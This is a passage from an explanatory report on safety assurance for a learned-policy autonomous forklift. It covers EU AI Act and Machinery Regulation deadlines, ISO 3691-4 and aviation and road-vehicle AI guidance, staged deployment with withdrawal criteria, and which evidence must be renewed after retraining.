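The programme's web page, DARPA's *ANSR*, gives no results against the targets. As grounds for confidence, the call cited earlier work, including a learned policy that avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a description of one of the funded projects, acknowledges that nobody had yet shown the expected advantages in convincing, large-scale examples.

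### The rules in late 2026

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Machinery Regulation sets a minimum number of examples. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to assess whether they have enough. It also requires these systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their lives. A developer with fifty examples could in principle comply, but would have to explain why fifty are enough.

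The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed the dates for these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Medical regulators are also working on common guidance, including IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which covers the whole life of a device.

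**Forklifts.** The Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose duties apply directly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission must instead add the relevant AI requirements to machinery law, to apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies earlier, from 20 January 2027.

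The Machinery Regulation has provisions for self-evolving systems, whose behaviour changes through machine learning. If such a system performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The machine must also stay within its defined task and space, record data about its safety decisions, and allow people to correct it. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. This may not matter for a forklift whose guard uses a laser scanner and conventional software, because the learned policy then performs no safety function.

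The standard for driverless industrial trucks is ISO 3691-4. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Automated Guided Vehicle Whitepaper* (2021), it assigns each safety function a performance level, which limits how often the equipment may fail dangerously. The level for detecting people is normally d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 340 years of continuous running without a failure. Manufacturers instead rely on duplicate circuits, automatic self-checks and the known reliability of the components. They have no comparable reliability data for the parts of a neural network.

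The performance level covers faults in the equipment and its control system, not people hidden from the scanner, so the staged encounters are still necessary.

Complying with the standard may not be enough after January 2027. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 3691-4* (2024), the Slovak edition of the European version, links its requirements to the directive that the Machinery Regulation replaces. Manufacturers will have to check for an updated link and cover any new requirements separately.

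**Aviation.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published proposals but not yet adopted final rules. It issued NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven AI that assists people or works with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

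In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with consultation open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and operations where there may be no person present. This wider scope matters for tools such as World2Rules, which combine learned components with explicit rules. The previous issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covered only machine learning, although EASA noted in it that strict safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

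In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and how they will detect changes in use. It sets no minimum number of examples. It also recommends matching the amount of evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. A runway warning system could rarely qualify, because a controller cannot independently check for every alarm it fails to give.

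**Road vehicles.** ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety and artificial intelligence*, it sets out properties that developers can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety consultancy exida (2025) says in slides that the specification requires developers to analyse their data for gaps, and that it can be unclear how to meet the requirements. Exida recommends checking that the training and test data cover the full range of each factor that affects the model. With few examples, developers can do this for single factors but not for combinations of them.

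The engineers therefore have to base the number of trials on the failure target and justify both to whoever assesses the truck.

### Staged release

The engineers can reduce the risk of being wrong by releasing the truck in stages. They can start with what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs while another stays in control. Here, a driver moves the pallets while the computer records what the policy would have done. This is safe, but it cannot show how the policy's small errors would add up, because the driver's actions determine what happens next.

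The truck can then drive itself in one closed aisle, by day and at low speed, with a supervisor holding a stop button. The engineers should count every necessary intervention as a failure, or the supervisor's skill will make the truck look better than it is. BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification. Driverless industrial trucks and their systems* stresses that the condition of the operating area strongly affects safety, so the first aisle should have a dry floor, clear markings and few blind corners.

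Each later stage adds one condition, such as different staff, a higher speed or the night shift. Applying the same target to the night shift requires another 299 failure-free moves on that shift.

The engineers should also agree in advance when to withdraw the truck. They should stop it immediately if it makes contact with a person or if the guard misses someone. For misplaced pallets, they could withdraw it after four in a batch of 100 moves, which is one working week. A truck that had worsened to misplacing 5 pallets in every 100 would trigger this rule in about 74% of weeks, while one that exactly met the target would trigger it in about 2%, or roughly once a year.

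### Retesting after new demonstrations

DARPA notes that retraining is not guaranteed to remove a defect, so recording a new demonstration and retraining the policy, the natural response to a failure, may not solve the problem. Waymo's cars kept committing school bus violations after the company had installed a fix. Retraining can also break behaviour that used to work. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

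| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New demonstrations | Placement test, confidence thresholds, and tests of tasks that the demonstrations do not show |
| A planning rule | Computer check of every situation, and trials of plans that use the rule |
| A camera | Placement test, confidence thresholds, and tests of the symbols |
| Brakes, tyres or floor surface | Brake tests and staged encounters |
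| A new aisle or shift | Placement test there, and a new count of people entering the truck's path |

The results of the staged encounters can remain valid after retraining because the tests did not rely on the policy to avoid people. The engineers only have to confirm that the new policy stays within the speeds and turns they tested, and that it does not take routes where it meets more people.

The placement test is harder to preserve. It takes three weeks, so a driver who added a demonstration every week would change the truck's behaviour before each test was finished. With monthly updates, 72% of the truck's moves in a year would be test moves. It is more practical to collect demonstrations for several months and retrain once, and until then to keep the truck away from situations it is known to handle badly.

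If the old policy's record justifies the same 90% starting confidence as before, the conservative Bayesian method could shorten the next test to 83 clean moves, or just over four days. To support that confidence, the engineers could run both policies on the same recorded scenes and check that they choose nearly the same actions except where the new demonstrations were meant to change them.
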